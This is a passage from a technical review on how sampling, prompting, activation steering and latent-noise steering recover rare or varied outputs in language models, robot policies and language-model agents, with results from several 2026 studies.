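Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who studied 14 language models, use two properties to explain the limits of adjusting temperature to recover missing rare outputs. A model has order calibration if every valid next token is at least as likely as every invalid one. It has shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid outputs it can lead to. For example, a token that can lead to ten valid stories should be ten times as likely as a token that can lead to only one.

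Temperature can't correct a ranking that puts worse tokens above better ones, because it doesn't change their order. Samplers that discard the lowest-ranked tokens don't change it either. In one experiment, researchers had Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters write a short story beginning with "In" and forced it to continue with tokens from far down its ranking. The token ranked 508th was a Chinese word, and a judge model gave the resulting English story 5 out of 10. The token ranked 42,273rd produced the opening "In cartoons" and a story that scored 10. A sampler that keeps enough tokens to include the 42,273rd must also keep the 508th.

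This evidence probably overstates the disorder. The threshold for a valid story was 9 out of 10, so a stray asterisk was enough to make a token invalid. The judge also agreed with human labels only 81% of the time, and its mistakes would make valid and invalid tokens look mixed even if the model had ranked them perfectly.

Even a slight misranking of valid and invalid tokens can matter in a long text, because the losses multiply. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each step, 12% of the valid outputs are still possible after 20 steps and 0.5% after 50. To keep more of them, the sampler has to admit more invalid tokens, and those errors multiply too.

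A model with perfect order can still have the wrong shape. Suppose each step has two valid tokens, these are the two most likely, and each token in the ranking is a tenth as likely as the one above it. The two valid tokens then share 99% of the probability, but the second is chosen only 9% of the time, compared with about half the time under an even split. Ten such steps allow $2^{10}=1{,}024$ valid outputs.

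| Temperature | Share of outputs that are valid | Effective number of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 21 |
| 2 | 35% | 248 |

With a good verifier, doubling the temperature is worthwhile here. But after a hundred such steps, 37% of outputs would be valid at temperature 1 and fewer than three in 100,000 at temperature 2, so raising the temperature is more useful for short answers than for long ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this for distributions that fall off in the same way. If the temperature must keep a given share of outputs valid, diversity shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that offer a real choice.

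They also tested the idea on tasks where they could list every valid answer, such as naming a random US state. One sampler was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, and kept that many from the top of the ranking. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this sampler could name every state equally often without mistakes. The model had ranked valid tokens above invalid ones, so an ordinary sampler failed only because it lacked the correct cutoff. Even the sampler with the correct cutoff fell short at producing random digits with a limit on their sum, because the model ranked some invalid tokens above valid ones.

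For open-ended prompts, the researchers built a filter that, for the first two steps, allowed only tokens the judge had approved, then let the model continue normally. The average distance in meaning between outputs was 0.40, compared with 0.25 for unfiltered sampling and 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff. They tuned each ordinary method for the most variety at a validity of at least 80%. These averages have a wide spread, but they suggest that the model could still produce the missing outputs. To find them, the judge had to assess a very large number of finished texts, so the researchers offer the filter as a diagnostic tool, not a practical sampler.

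### Asking for a list

Verbalized sampling is a prompting method that asks a model for several answers in a single output, with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee, after which a program draws one from the list. Human raters prefer familiar text, which makes a post-trained model's single answer a typical one. The method is meant to get around this by asking for a list, since even a typical list contains several answers. Jang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models are bad at drawing from a distribution described in words, and verbalized sampling also avoids this weakness by having a program do the drawing.

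Best-of-N doesn't need to sample from the list, because the verifier can score every item. The probabilities are then useful only if asking for them improves the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list all possible answers, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o. It measured the total quality of the distinct answers as a percentage of the highest possible total. The simple questions have a fixed set of correct answers, and the open-ended ones come from NoveltyBench. The table shows the scores for 50 answers.

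| Request | Llama, simple | Llama, open-ended | GPT-4o, simple | GPT-4o, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 88.6 | 10.0 | 89.8 | 11.0 |
| List all, with probabilities | 89.8 | 9.2 | 84.3 | 8.7 |
| List all, as a system instruction | 72.0 | 8.9 | 68.1 | 7.3 |
| Original verbalized sampling, as a system instruction | 79.2 | 9.1 | 68.6 | 7.3 |

In an ordinary prompt, asking for probabilities made little difference to Llama and lowered both of GPT-4o's scores. The original version of verbalized sampling did worse than a plain request in an ordinary prompt, but a plain request given as a system instruction did no better than the original version. This weakens the case against the method, though the comparison still gives little reason to ask for probabilities. It also can't show whether larger models gain more from the method, because it covers only two models, from different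 developers.

Asking for a list, however, clearly produces more distinct answers. The same study collected 50 answers to each of a set of real user prompts, using one of 18 models, chosen at random for each prompt. Asking for one answer at a time gave 13.7 distinct answers on average, two at a time gave 18.3, and all 50 at once gave 27.8. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, which is also why NoveltyBench's in-context regeneration worked so well.

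Average quality fell from 4.9 out of 10 for single answers to 3.7 for listed ones, and it fell further towards the end of each list. On another set of prompts, the listed answers were only about a third as long as the single ones. Asking for a list is therefore a good way to find ideas but not to get finished stories. A program could ask for a list of short ideas first, then have the model develop each one separately.

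Choosing a model for each prompt can also help. On the real user prompts, the best single model was the smallest OLMo 2, with one billion parameters, which scored 23.8% by giving many distinct answers of low quality. Picking the best of the 18 models for each prompt would have scored 33.0%. A program trained to choose a model from the prompt alone scored 26.3%. On the NoveltyBench researchers' own prompts, the program's advantage over the best single model was not statistically significant.

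These methods leave the model unchanged, whereas *PRISM* (2026) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) retrain it so that a control signal can select the kind of answer it gives.

### Steering through activations

An activation edit can make a rare output common without anyone finding the right words for it. The effect is easiest to calculate at the last layer, where the model computes each token's score as a weighted sum of its activations. Suppose we add a fixed vector there with strength $s$. This raises the score of token $i$ by $s\,a_i$, where $a_i$ depends on how well the token matches the vector, and the probabilities become

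$$q_i\propto p_i\,e^{s a_i}$$

This has the same form as the result of reward training with a penalty, but the user chooses what to favour and can turn it off.

Suppose a model asked for a pet answers "dog" 98% of the time and "parrot" the other 2%. The vector has $a=1$ for "parrot" and $a=0$ for "dog".

| Strength | Probability of parrot | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.56 |
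| 4 | 53% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.12 |

The same edit therefore raises variety at moderate strength and lowers it at high strength. A study that measured diversity at only one strength could find either effect. Someone who plans to choose among samples would want a strength near 4, while someone who just wants a parrot would use 8, even though the outputs there are all alike.

The calculation also shows that low diversity is less of an obstacle to this kind of steering than to best-of-N, because the number of draws needed grows in proportion to the output's rarity, while the strength needed grows with the logarithm of that rarity. When the parrot has a probability of 2%, best-of-N needs 35 draws for even odds of seeing one, and steering needs a strength of 3.9 to make the parrot as likely as the dog. If the parrot were a hundred times rarer, best-of-N would need about 3,500 draws, but steering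 would need a strength of only 8.5.

In practice, researchers often apply edits in earlier layers, and the later layers transform the change in ways that are hard to predict. A strong edit can also push the activations far from anything the network normally handles. The vector also raises the scores of every other token that matches it, including unwanted ones. *GenCtrl*'s method could measure which outputs an activation edit makes reachable, but the paper's experiments use only prompts.

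An edit can also aim to increase variety without choosing a target. Bhat and colleagues made such edits in FLUX.1-dev, and Wang and colleagues made them in Infinity. The 8-billion-parameter version of Infinity gained slightly less recall than the 2-billion-parameter version, but it started with higher recall, and two sizes are too few to show a trend.

### Knowing what to ask for

A model that always gives the same output for the same input can't produce more distinct outputs than it receives distinct inputs. *GenCtrl* proves a version of this for both language and image models. A user who replaces sampling with prompting therefore has to supply the variety that used to come from randomness. Picking out one of 1,024 possible outputs takes ten bits of information, or ten yes-or-no decisions. A user who steers with prompts, examples or a steering vector has to make those decisions in advance,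 whereas best-of-N generates candidates at random and the user only has to recognise a good one.

This is easy when the missing output has a name, like the city in Kenya, but much harder when someone wants an unfamiliar story idea, because they can't describe it until they have seen it. Researchers usually build a steering vector from examples of the wanted property, so they must already have some of the missing outputs. The five examples used to control Qwen3's formality came from people who knew what text at each level of formality looked like.

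Lists help with this because the user can recognise an item without having thought of it. A program can also rephrase an image prompt or a robot's instruction at random and score the results, which doesn't require knowing what is missing. But if a model falls back on the same default whatever the wording, as Qwen3 often did with its stock sentences, this search would return the same few outputs as repeated sampling.

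## Sampling noise and actions in robot policies

Rewording an instruction is one way to move a model away from its default behavior. Many robot policies are diffusion or flow models, so a program can also do this by learning which latent noise leads to good actions.

### From latent noise to movement

In a flow policy, let $z$ be the noise vector, $A_t$ the partly finished action at time $t$, $o$ what the robot observes and $l$ the instruction. The network's velocity $v$ then determines how the action develops:

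$$\frac{dA_t}{dt}=v(A_t,t,o,l),\qquad A_0=z$$

With ten steps, the program adds a tenth of the current velocity ten times. The result, $A_1$, is the finished action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before it observes the scene again. π0, a vision-language-action model with 3.3 billion parameters, generates 50 movements at a time with 32 numbers for each, so its noise vector and chunk each have 1,600 entries.

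Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and the people who demonstrated the task went left 1% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that the noise is a single number. The policy then moves left when the noise is in its lowest 1%, below −2.33. As in the cup example, ordinary sampling needs 69 draws for a 50% chance of seeing that move, but a program that has learned how noise maps to actions can set the noise to −2.5 and go left every time.

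Concentration still matters, because the policy was trained only on Gaussian noise and may behave erratically when the noise is extreme. If the demonstrators had gone left once in a million times, the program would need a noise value below −4.75 to make the policy go left, and such values almost never occur in training. This is less of a limit when the noise has many entries, because small changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the action.

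The choice of noise can decide whether a robot succeeds. In *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran one policy repeatedly from the same starting scene, changing only the noise, and some runs succeeded while others failed. The differences may be slight at first, but they can accumulate because each chunk of actions changes what the robot sees next. Yao and colleagues conclude that a single failure doesn't prove that a policy can't do the task. They illustrate this with one representative scene, which doesn't show how often changing the noise changes the outcome.

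DreamZero-14B is a world-action model, which generates a video of what will happen along with the robot's movements. Its released version reuses one fixed noise draw. In *LoRN*, Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) instead redrew the video noise at every decision. Success rose from 25% to 42% on one task and fell from 49% to 30% on another.

### Learning which noise to use

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* introduced DSRL, a method that treats the frozen robot policy as part of the robot's surroundings. Choosing a noise vector then becomes the "action" that reinforcement learning improves.

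At each decision, a small network called the actor receives the observation and outputs a noise vector. The frozen policy turns this vector into a chunk of actions, which the robot carries out. The program stores the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. It uses these records to train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. It then adjusts the actor towards noise with high estimated reward. The method only requires feeding noise into the robot policy and reading the resulting action, without access to the policy's weights.

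Many noise vectors may lead to nearly the same action, so one version of DSRL trains two critics, one to rate actions and one to rate noise vectors. To train the noise critic, the program draws random noise, runs the frozen policy on it and trains the critic to reproduce the action critic's rating of the resulting action. The noise critic can then rate noise that the robot has never tried. In a simulated manipulation task, this version needed about half as many samples as the version with only a noise critic. Low diversity therefore has a small advantage here, because a policy with fewer distinct actions gives the robot less to try out, but it also leaves fewer actions to choose from.

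The researchers tested DSRL on real robots with these results:

| Task | Before | After | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl (small single-task policy) | 2/10 | 9/10 | about 40 |
| Turn on a toaster (π0) | 5/20 | 18/20 | 80 |
| Put a spoon on a plate (π0) | 15/20 | 19/20 | 65 |

The cube policy evidently produced varied enough actions for steering to work, even though it had learned from only ten demonstrations.

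In simulation, DSRL raised π0's success on a pick-and-place task from about 20% to nearly 100%. V-GPS, which samples actions from the policy and uses a learned value function to choose among them, brought no significant improvement on the same task. This favours learning the noise over choosing among samples, but V-GPS may have failed because its value function was poor, not because the samples were too alike.

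In another test, the critic and actor learned only from recorded data. Without steering, the policies succeeded at most 3% of the time on each of the ten tasks. DSRL reached 88% on one task and 93% on another, but stayed at zero on two. Other methods reached 27% and 16% on those two, so the tasks could be learned at least partly from the data.

Steering can take a policy from 0% to 88% success using only actions the policy already produces, because a task takes many decisions and their chances of success multiply. Suppose a robot needs 15 good action chunks in a row and each has a 70% chance of being good. It will finish the task only 0.5% of the time, but drawing eight chunks per decision and choosing among them with a perfect verifier would raise this to 99.9%. A policy with a low success rate can therefore still have high coverage of good actions at each decision.

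The same multiplication means that low coverage greatly reduces the chance of completing the task. If each chunk has only a 5% chance of being good, a robot using eight draws per decision and a perfect verifier would complete the task about once in 12 million attempts. Raising its success rate to 90% would take 97 draws per decision.

### Whether a policy still responds to its noise

The DSRL researchers acknowledge that a policy with highly concentrated actions might not offer enough options, and that they can't predict how much a given policy will improve. Some of their tests address this indirectly. They trained policies on demonstrations by experienced, adequate and inexperienced operators, and one on all three sets together. The combined set contains more ways to do the task, but the policy trained on it was no easier to steer. Training for 9,000 passes through the data instead of 3,000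 also made almost no difference, although they had thought an overfitted policy might be harder to steer. They didn't report how much the actions varied in any of these policies, so the policies may not have differed in diversity at all.

In *AWLS*, Tang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy responds to its noise by changing the noise slightly and recording how far the action moved. They studied one-step policies, which turn noise into an action chunk in a single pass through the network. As these policies learned to imitate demonstrations, their sensitivity to noise could fall late in training, even after their success rate had stopped improving.

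They therefore proposed using an earlier version of the policy. They took several samples from each saved version and kept the versions whose best sample was nearly as close to the demonstrations as the final version's. From these, they chose the one most sensitive to noise. On four simulated tasks, steering this version gave a success rate of 62.2%. Steering the version that was best at imitation gave 54.0%, slightly below the 55.5% of an unsteered policy.

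This is the most direct evidence from robots that lost diversity weakens steering, because the steering method was the same and only the frozen policy differed. It isn't conclusive, since with 240 trials per variant, the difference of 8.2 points has a standard error of roughly 4.5 points. It also seems to conflict with the DSRL result on training length, though AWLS uses another kind of policy and learns from recorded data instead of new attempts. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* evidently met a similar problem, since it stopped training early to keep best-of-N useful.

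Steering can itself reduce variety. AWLS trains a small network to correct the noise so that the frozen policy reproduces demonstrated actions, with more weight on the better ones. If $G$ is the policy's action for random noise and $a$ is the demonstrated action, the average squared error splits into

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|G-a\|^2=\|\mathbb{E}\,G-a\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|G-\mathbb{E}\,G\|^2$$

The last term is the spread of the policy's own actions. Training can lower the error by making the actions more alike, even if their average doesn't get closer to the demonstration. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this effect and found that correcting the original noise preserved more variety than replacing it with a network's output.

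The robots did better despite the reduced variety. Across five real tasks, the unsteered policy succeeded in 45 of 100 attempts and AWLS in 65. When a robot has one fixed task and demonstrations of uneven quality, the goal is to move away from the worse demonstrations.

### Why noise steering fails on some large policies

To handle π0's 1,600 noise entries, DSRL's actor chooses only 32 numbers, which the program repeats for all 50 movements. World-action models have far more noise because they need it for the video as well as the movements. Liu and colleagues studied models ranging from a small diffusion policy with 28 noise entries to Cosmos3-Edge, an Nvidia model with 506,880 entries for its video alone. They give two reasons other than lost diversity why existing methods fail on the large inputs.

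An actor that sets each entry of a large model's noise vector separately has to choose about half a million numbers at every decision. The size of the vector also affects how much its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, varies. A Gaussian vector with $N$ entries has a length close to $\sqrt N$, which typically varies by a fraction $1/\sqrt{2N}$ of that. This is about 13% with 28 entries but only 0.1% with 506,880, so a large model is trained on noise of almost exactly one length.

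Some models fail unless the noise is close to its normal length. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the noise by a constant, Cosmos3-Edge failed below 0.95 and above 1.05. DSRL's method of choosing noise produced video noise vectors for Cosmos3-Edge at 0.003 times the normal length, and the robot never succeeded. DreamZero-14B kept its success rate from 0.1 to 1.2 and failed only by 1.5. Its video noise has 112,640 entries, so a large noise input doesn't always make a model this sensitive to length.

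Their own method, LoRN, addresses both problems. The actor outputs only a few numbers, usually 32. A fixed random matrix turns these into a direction $d$ of length 1 in the full noise space, and the program mixes this direction with fresh Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z=\sqrt{1-s^2}\,\epsilon+s\sqrt N\,d$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the steering, from 0 to 1. The random part contributes an average squared length of $(1-s^2)N$ and the chosen part $s^2N$, so the total averages $N$ at any strength. With a maximum strength of 0.9, LoRN succeeded 46% of the time on a task in which Cosmos3-Edge moves a mustard bottle. When the program added the chosen direction without shrinking the random part, the vectors were about 1.7 times too long and the success rate was zero.

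It may seem surprising that 32 numbers can control half a million. Suppose a share $p$ of all noise vectors leads to an action that is better than average by some chosen margin. Liu and colleagues prove that a random space with $r$ dimensions misses all of these vectors with probability at most

$$(1-p)^r$$

This bound has the same form as the chance that $r$ independent draws all miss, and it doesn't depend on the number of noise entries. If $p$ is 20%, the chance of a miss in a 32-dimensional space is at most 0.08%. If $p$ is 1%, the bound is 72%, which guarantees little. Diversity therefore affects the bound through $p$, because if nearly all noise gives the same action, hardly any of it can give a better one. Liu and colleagues haven't measured $p$ on robot tasks.

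They did measure how much the action changes, on average, when they redraw either the video noise or the movement noise for a fixed observation. The video noise had a much larger effect in all three world-action models. The table compares the ratio of the two effects with the average success rates when LoRN or DSRL steered the policy.

| Model | Effect of video noise relative to action noise | Unsteered | DSRL, action noise | LoRN, action noise | LoRN, video noise |
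|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Edge (4 tasks) | 6.1 | 36% | 40% | 37% | 64% |
| DreamZero-14B (4 tasks) | 5.5 | 45% | 50% | 52% | 77% |
| DreamZero-5B (2 tasks) | 3.3 | 52% | 69% | 60% | 64% |

On the first two models, the same steering method improved success only a little when it steered the noise that barely changes the actions, but a lot when it steered the noise that changes them more. On DreamZero-5B, the two kinds of noise are closer in their effect on the actions, and the difference in success was also smaller. This fits the view that steering by noise needs outputs that vary with the noise, although Liu and colleagues used the measurement of this variation only to decide which input to steer.

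Three models are too few to establish the pattern, and one of the tasks goes against it. When DreamZero-5B moved a moka pot, video noise changed its actions 3.3 times as much as action noise did, but steering the video noise lowered success from 56% to 48%. Steering the action noise with DSRL raised it from 56% to 69%. For steering to work, the actions have to vary in ways that help with the task, and the distance between actions doesn't measure that.

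LoRN also found useful behaviour that ordinary sampling seldom produced. GR00T N1.7, another Nvidia policy, failed all ten attempts at each of two tasks on a real robot. With steering learned entirely in simulation, it succeeded in six of ten attempts at one task and four of ten at the other. Steering alone couldn't fix every policy. The released version of π0.5, a successor to π0, never passed a cube from one arm to the other in 120 simulated and ten real attempts, so Liu and colleagues first trained it on 50 demonstrations. It then succeeded in three of ten real attempts without steering and eight of ten with LoRN.

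### Rephrasing the instruction

Vision-language-action models also respond to the wording of the instruction, so rewording it gives best-of-N a second source of variety. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, compared this source with the usual one, sampling noise. They took 1,000 moments from recorded demonstrations, generated candidate actions for each and measured how far the closest candidate was from the human operator's action. This is best-of-N with a perfect verifier if the operator's action is the only right one.

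Rephrasing the instruction consistently gave a lower error than drawing repeatedly from the policy with the original wording. It also beat a method that fits a Gaussian distribution to a few sampled actions and draws the rest from that. Combining the two sources, with several actions for each rephrasing, gave the lowest error of all. For every method, the error $e$ fell roughly as a power of the number of candidates $k$,

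$$e\approx a\,k^{b}$$

with $b$ negative, so each doubling of $k$ removes the same fraction of the remaining error. If $b$ were −0.1, for example, this would be about 7%.

The combination's success is slightly puzzling. If each rephrasing were an independent chance of finding a good wording, drawing one action from each would work better, since several actions from one wording share its faults. The result suggests that new rephrasings soon stop adding much, perhaps partly because the language model that writes them produces too little variety.

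Kwok and colleagues then built a system with a real verifier. A language model writes eight versions of the instruction before the robot starts, and the policy proposes five actions for each. The verifier, a one-billion-parameter network named CoVer, scores how well each action fits the scene and the original instruction. The system picks the wording whose actions have the highest average score, then the highest-scoring action under that wording.

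They tested it in simulation with deliberately difficult instructions. π0 alone succeeded 41.5% of the time on familiar tasks and 29.7% on scenes with distracting objects and clutter. Using one random rephrasing without a verifier gave 42.3% and 28.7%, so variety did not help without selection. Success with the random rephrasing also varied widely between tasks, at 78% on one and 1% on another. Adding the full system to π0 raised success by 16 points on the familiar tasks and 31 points on the cluttered scenes.

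Retraining π0 on rephrased instructions helped much less on the familiar tasks, raising success only to 44%. The retrained policy with the verifier reached 65.5% and 62.0%. The gains would probably be smaller with clear instructions, because awkward ones favour a method that rewrites them.

Sampling also takes time that a moving robot may not have. On one graphics card, π0.5 took 56 milliseconds to generate one action and 445 to generate 16, while the verifier added about 8 milliseconds. A robot that chooses among 16 actions can therefore make about two decisions a second. At the same rate, the 97 draws in the earlier example would take around two and a half seconds per decision.

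### When the verifier is wrong

As with language models, a wider choice of actions also gives a flawed verifier more chances to pick a bad one. In robots, the verifier is often a critic trained on a limited set of demonstrations, and its estimates are least reliable for actions not in that set.

Restricting the actor to the policy's own outputs gives some protection against the critic's mistakes. When DSRL learns from recorded data, its critic mostly rates actions like those in the data, because that is what the frozen policy produces. The researchers also limited the size of each noise entry. They recommend a limit between 1 and 3 when the robot can try out its actions, and between 0.5 and 1.5 when it can't. They tuned the lower limit for each task. A narrower range seems safer when nothing can correct the critic's mistakes.

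This protection has limits. Tang and colleagues mixed good demonstrations with noisy ones that usually failed, and compared AWLS with a method that follows the critic's estimates directly. The direct method moved many of the robot's trajectories towards the good demonstrations, but a noticeable share resembled neither kind. With AWLS, the trajectories stayed close to the good demonstrations. AWLS uses the critic only to weight demonstrated actions, on a scale from 1 to about 20, so a mistaken estimate can emphasise the wrong demonstration but can't steer the policy towards an action that wasn't demonstrated. In a separate comparison, steering that followed the critic directly did no better than the unsteered policy.

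A verifier can also work well in one setting and poorly in another. Kwok and colleagues tested RoboMonkey, an earlier system that resamples actions and scores them with a seven-billion-parameter verifier. It failed to pick the best actions under their difficult instructions, which they attribute to the difference from its training data. They reduced the errors of their own, much smaller verifier by averaging over three separately trained copies. They also judged each wording by the average score of five actions, which should prevent a single overrated action from determining which wording is chosen.

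In these cases, verifiers misjudged robot actions. This is weaker evidence than the decline with larger $N$ that Huang and colleagues measured in language models, but it still suggests that low diversity does less harm when the verifier is unreliable, because the usual action may be safer than an unusual one that the verifier scores highly.

### Fine-tuning on varied attempts

Variety is also useful for improving the policy itself. Yao and colleagues fine-tune a vision-language-action model on its own attempts. They reset a scene repeatedly and draw new noise each time, which gives a range of trajectories. They then add a small random change $\epsilon$ to each trajectory $\tau$, have the robot carry it out and record the result $J$, which is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The direction of improvement is

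$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\tau+\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the random changes. The training moves the policy towards changes that led to success and away from those that led to failure.

The method needs a mixture of successes and failures. If every attempt has the same result, $J$ is constant and the random changes average out to zero, so the policy learns nothing. If a policy always does nearly the same thing, the added changes could still produce some successes and some failures, but they only produce behaviour close to what the policy already does.

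Yao and colleagues prefer this to ruling out bad noise vectors, because a task involves many chunks, each with its own noise, and it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. The bad vectors also differ from scene to scene. DSRL partly answers this objection, since its actor chooses new noise for every observation and its critic learns to estimate the long-run effect. Yao and colleagues report improvements comparable to those of reinforcement learning, without training a critic. However, their method requires resetting the same scene many times, which is a serious problem on a real robot, though a minor one in simulation.

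### Policies of different sizes

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to a controlled comparison by size. The researchers trained diffusion policies of different widths on the same demonstrations and steered them all with DSRL, in one simulated task that involves picking up a can. The policies' initial success rates varied a lot, but DSRL could steer every one. Two policies, with layers 512 and 1,024 units wide, started from essentially the same success rate, and DSRL improved the wider one faster.

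The researchers suggest that the wider policy may have captured more of the different ways to do the task. If so, size increased useful variety, much as it did in base language models. They didn't test this hypothesis by comparing the spread of the two policies' actions. Both networks are also very small compared with π0, and the result concerns learned noise, not best-of-N.

The LoRN results include larger models but don't isolate the effect of size. On the same four tasks, steering the video noise gained 28 percentage points for Cosmos3-Edge and 32 for DreamZero-14B. It gained 12 points for DreamZero-5B on two other tasks. The larger DreamZero model gained more, the opposite of what we'd expect if size made policies harder to steer. But the two models' tasks, training data and amount of steering practice all differed, and Liu and colleagues caution that their measure of action spread can't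 be compared between models.

None of these robot studies varies policy size while keeping the training data, the verifier and the number of sampled actions the same. The width comparison fixes the data and the steering method, but it doesn't use a verifier to choose among a fixed number of candidates. Kwok and colleagues use such a verifier with both π0 and π0.5, but they test the two policies on different benchmarks, and the policies differ in much more than size.

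## Sampling actions in language-model agents

A language-model agent writes its actions as text, whereas a robot policy outputs its movements as numbers. At each step, a program gives the model the goal, the history so far and the latest observation. The model writes a reply, often starting with some reasoning, and the program reads an action from it, such as a click, a search or a command in a game. The program carries out the action and returns the result.

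Many different replies can contain the same action. If $Y$ is the reply and $A$ the action in it, the entropy of the replies splits into two parts:

$$H(Y)=H(A)+H(Y\mid A)$$

$H(A)$ is the variety of actions, and $H(Y\mid A)$ is the variety of wording for a given action. A higher temperature may mostly add variety of wording, as Li and Tao suggested for their crossword search. It may also produce replies with no usable action. Small differences in wording can also matter a lot. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gives the example of "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box", which differ by one word but lead to different places in a game.

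Agents often settle on one action early. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) tested this with a two-armed bandit, a game in which the player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average payoffs. Even when both options had the same average payoff, the agent nearly always ended up choosing only one of them. This does no harm when the options are equal, but when they are not, the agent may never find out that the other one is better.

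Best-of-N sampling can help an agent at every turn. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a second language model picks one of several candidate actions without simulating their outcomes. The paper warns that a larger pool isn't necessarily better, as Huang and colleagues found for single answers.

### Board games with several best moves

In most tasks, nobody has a complete list of an agent's good options, so it is hard to tell whether training removed any. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, avoided this problem by using tic-tac-toe and three harder variants, for which a search program can list the best moves. (In the largest variant, with 25 squares, the program looks only four moves ahead and then estimates.) They tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 200 positions per game, sampled eight moves for each position and calculated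 their entropy.

A player that makes fewer mistakes will have less varied moves, so Sha and colleagues worked out the highest entropy possible at each level of accuracy. If a position has $n$ legal moves, of which $k$ are optimal, and the model plays an optimal one with probability $p$, the ceiling is

$$H_{\max}=h(p)+p\log_2 k+(1-p)\log_2(n-k)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. A model reaches the ceiling by dividing $p$ evenly among the best moves and the rest evenly among the others. With six legal moves, two of them optimal, the ceiling is 1.57 bits at 90% accuracy and 1 bit at perfect accuracy. A model that always plays the same optimal move has an entropy of zero, so it has lost one bit that accuracy didn't require it to lose.

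Fine-tuning on one optimal move per position pushed the model well below this ceiling. Most of the drop came in the first few passes through the data, before accuracy had improved much. The choice of training moves seems to have caused it. When a position had several best moves, the data included only the one the search program listed first, so a model that learned the data perfectly would never play the others.

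The gap below the ceiling exaggerates the loss of useful variety, because the ceiling also counts variety among bad moves. In the same six-move position, a model with 50% accuracy has a ceiling of 2.5 bits, but only half a bit comes from spreading its play across the two best moves. Eight samples also tend to understate entropy. A model that chose evenly among four moves would have a true entropy of 2 bits, but eight samples would show about 1.7 on average. Neither problem explains the results on positions from the training data, where the model fine-tuned to reason was accurate but had almost no entropy, evidently because it had stopped playing the other best moves.

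Reasoning before each move narrowed the choice further. Sha and colleagues compared moves made with and without reasoning across four games, three versions of the model, and familiar and new positions. Reasoning lowered the entropy of the moves in 21 of the 24 comparisons, and in the other three the moves were already almost fixed either way. Yet accuracy improved substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Sha and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a slight preference for one move and strengthens it by repeatedly justifying that move, but they didn't test this explanation.

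Training on all the optimal moves, with the same total number of examples, preserved some of the variety. When the resulting model reasoned before moving, it was about as accurate on familiar positions as the model trained on single moves, and its play was more varied in all four games. Without reasoning, it was often less accurate.

Raising the temperature was a poor substitute for better data. An increase from 0.3 to 0.8 raised the entropy of whole games by 0.73 in the original model but by only 0.09 after fine-tuning on single moves. This supports Branwen's view that temperature has little effect on a collapsed model.

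A better prompt can also narrow an agent's play without any training. Sha and colleagues used an automatic method to find a prompt that made the original model stronger. With that prompt, the number of distinct games among 200 played against one simple opponent fell from 96 to 6.

### Losing invalid moves and losing valid ones

Best-of-N loses nothing useful if training removes only invalid actions. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma et al., 2026) examined whether reinforcement learning with automatic checks also removes valid ones. It compared models trained this way with distilled models, which had learned from worked solutions, usually written by stronger models.

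Researchers collected about 20,000 correct solutions to competition mathematics problems from four models and merged steps with the same meaning, so that each problem became a tree of alternative approaches. They then sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 points in these trees and used another language model to group the continuations by meaning. Adding reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct continuations per point by about eight for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and about two for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

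These are modest losses for 128 draws, and some of the lost continuations may have been mistakes, because the grouping was based on meaning, not correctness. Mazes allow a cleaner test, since a program can check whether a move runs into a wall. Saha and colleagues had two versions of Qwen3 solve 500 mazes under three conditions. In one, a program blocked every illegal move. In another, it blocked a single move on the shortest path, leaving a detour of three or four extra steps on average.

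| Condition | Solved by distilled model | Solved after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Illegal moves blocked | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| One move on the shortest path blocked | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Blocking illegal moves is equivalent to redrawing each move until it is legal, so it amounts to sampling with a verifier that only checks for walls. With illegal moves blocked, the model that was worse by itself became much better than the other. Reinforcement learning had trained the other model to avoid walls, but it had apparently also made useful legal moves less likely.

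The filter made up for another weakness of the distilled model. At positions where the agent had to reverse its last move to reach the goal, the distilled Qwen3 gave the reversal an average probability of 0.7%, compared with 15.4% after reinforcement learning. At a dead end, reversing is the only legal move, so the filter forces both models to turn back. With the filter, the models differ mainly in how they choose among legal moves, and there the distilled model did better. Greater variety is a likely reason, though the experiment can't rule out that reinforcement learning taught the other model some bad preferences.

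The result with one move blocked is weaker evidence. Success fell by 65% in the model trained with reinforcement learning and by 50% in the distilled model. Saha and colleagues take this as a sign that the reinforcement-learning model depends more on one route, but both models solved so few mazes that the difference could easily be chance.

### Asking for actions and scoring them whole

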